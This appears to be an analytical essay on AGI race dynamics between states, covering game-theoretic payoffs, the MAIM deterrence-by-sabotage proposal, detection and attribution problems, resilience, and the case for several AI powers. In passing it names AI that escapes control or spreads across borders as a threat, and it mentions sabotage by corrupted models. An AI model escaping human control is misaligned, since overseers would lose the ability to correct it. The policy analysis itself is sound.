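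*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work, endangers even the winner, through misuse, a preventive attack or AI that escapes control. The paper therefore questions the payoffs assumed by people who favour racing, who treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. In their version, two states get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. With those payoffs, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does.

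Suppose, for illustration, that racing brings a 30 percent chance of a disaster worth 0. Racing alone is then worth 2.8, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a state should hold back if it trusts the others to do the same. Racing against other racers is worth 1.4, which is still better than the 0 from holding back while others race. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if a state is more than 87.5 percent sure that everyone else will. If each rival is 90 percent likely to hold back, a state should hold back when there are two powers but not when there are three, because the chance that both rivals hold back is only 81 percent.

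### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang doubt that rivals would let anyone finish such a race. They argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state about to pull far ahead in AI would threaten the survival of others whether it controlled the AI or lost control of it. Rivals would disable the project before it got that far, and states that expected this would be discouraged from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

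According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the sabotage could start with cyberattacks and corrupted models and end with the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. The paper argues that such a standoff is probably safer than an open arms race, though states might still build AI they could not control.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, laboratories have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Its main red line is AI research that runs entirely without people, which could produce a decisive lead. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation, MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds.

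The red line is hard to draw because, as Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. The share of Anthropic's research that AI does with little supervision has been rising in this way, and nobody has said at what percentage Beijing should act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work, citing American warnings that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. But Wildeford and Delaney argue that this kind of warning counts against MAIM, because China would have to risk nuclear war to sabotage an American data centre.

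Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also argue, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project from attack would at least make it slower and more expensive.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could see enough of their rivals' AI progress for deterrence to work. Satellites can find data centres but not a better algorithm, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025. A false alarm could start a war, while a missed breakthrough could let a rival dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence has these problems. That is true, but it doesn't show that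 threats of sabotage would solve them.

#### Sabotage with three or more powers

Even a world with two AI poles has more than two possible saboteurs, though most of this debate covers only the United States and China. Sabotage requires hackers or missiles, not a frontier model. Iran's drones knocked out Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and Iran is nowhere near being an AI pole. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves worry that a state like Russia, with a weak AI programme, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

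When more rivals watch each project, at least one is more likely to detect a real bid for dominance, but at least one is also more likely to raise a false alarm. Suppose each rival has a 60 percent chance of noticing a real bid and a 5 percent chance each year of mistaking an ordinary project for one. If they judge independently, going from one rival to four cuts the chance that everyone misses a real bid from 40 percent to under 3 percent. It also raises the yearly chance of at least one false alarm from 5 percent to about 19 percent.

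In practice, detection would probably improve less than this. Each intelligence service would have to watch four foreign programmes instead of one, and each programme may contain many laboratories. A state that did notice a bid might also wait for another to act, because the state that sabotaged it would face retaliation alone while all of them shared the benefit.

Attacks also become harder to attribute. When only two powers exist, the victim has one obvious suspect. With five powers, it has four suspects, and Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage stops a project whoever carries it out. The threat of sabotage may therefore still deter, but peace would remain at risk because the victim could retaliate against a state that did nothing, which a third power might even want.

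#### Surviving a rival's success

Researchers at RAND have proposed relying less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient so that the country has less reason to panic about who reaches AGI first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. RAND has also argued that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it withstood AI accidents better than the winner.

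Resilience suits a world of several powers because a state can improve its own defences without knowing what four rivals are doing. But resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works best if data centres stay vulnerable. The UAE is already hardening its planned sites, and other governments that have watched the Gulf war will probably not leave theirs exposed for the sake of deterrence.

### The case for several powers

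An old argument for having several powers is that people need somewhere to flee. Edward Gibbon wrote that when one man ruled the Roman Empire, the world became "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies". If one government had AI far beyond everyone else's, its critics might have no safe place to go. This danger could also apply to democracies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. Other powers could shelter exiles, publish what the leading state suppressed and refuse its orders.

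Having several AI powers protects against a world tyrant much better than against a tyrant within one country. Five AI powers could each oppress their own citizens and use the threat from the other four as an excuse.

Variety among AI models also protects against one supplier's mistakes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. China largely escaped because few of its companies used the product. A flaw in an AI model that every hospital relied on could do much more harm. If hospitals used different models, those without the flaw could keep working. This helps only if the models differ enough, and developers who copy one another's methods or distil one another's models may copy the flaws too. Variety doesn't protect against an AI that escapes control and spreads across borders, because everyone's risk then depends on the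 least careful developer.

Weaker states gain room to bargain when they can choose between suppliers. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt turned to the Soviet Union, which later financed it. Most of this benefit comes from having a second supplier. A third helps mainly when the first two want the same concessions or neglect the same customers. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed, so two rival suppliers do not guarantee their customers influence over the technology.

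### War, accident and domination

People who disagree about the right number of AI powers are often afraid of different things:

| Danger | One pole | Two poles | Several poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between great powers | Low once the lead is secure, high while a state is winning it | One rivalry, which both sides watch closely | More chances to misjudge, though each rival gets less attention |
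| Accident | One government could slow everyone down, but its companies may still race | Strong pressure to cut corners, which one agreement could ease | Usually more pressure, and agreement needs more signatures |
| Domination | Highest, because everything depends on the winner's restraint | Each pole can block the other | Lowest for the world, though not for each power's own citizens |

The danger of great-power war also depends on smaller conflicts. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, divide the risk that small wars lead to great-power war into four factors: how often small wars happen, how often great powers join on opposing sides, how often that leads to escalation, and how often diplomats fail to defuse the crisis. They cite a count of 61 conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. In the Cold War, patrons often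 had hours to decide and could restrain the forces they backed, but AI may shorten that time. A single pole has no rival to back the other side, and each additional pole adds a possible patron. Kempkey and colleagues say they judge only the direction of these effects, not their size.

How states become poles may affect the danger more than how many poles there are. A government that sees another about to overtake it has a reason to attack early, whether a second power is catching up with the first or one power is pulling ahead of all the others. Other states have time to adjust to a slow, visible rise, but not to a secret programme that suddenly succeeds.

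It also matters who the newcomer is. In the race model, adding a team does less harm if hostility falls at the same time. If Europe became the third pole and exchanged safety research and incident warnings with American laboratories, it would still compete with them but would have less reason to cut corners to win. A third pole that neither Washington nor Beijing trusted would add a new rivalry with each of them.
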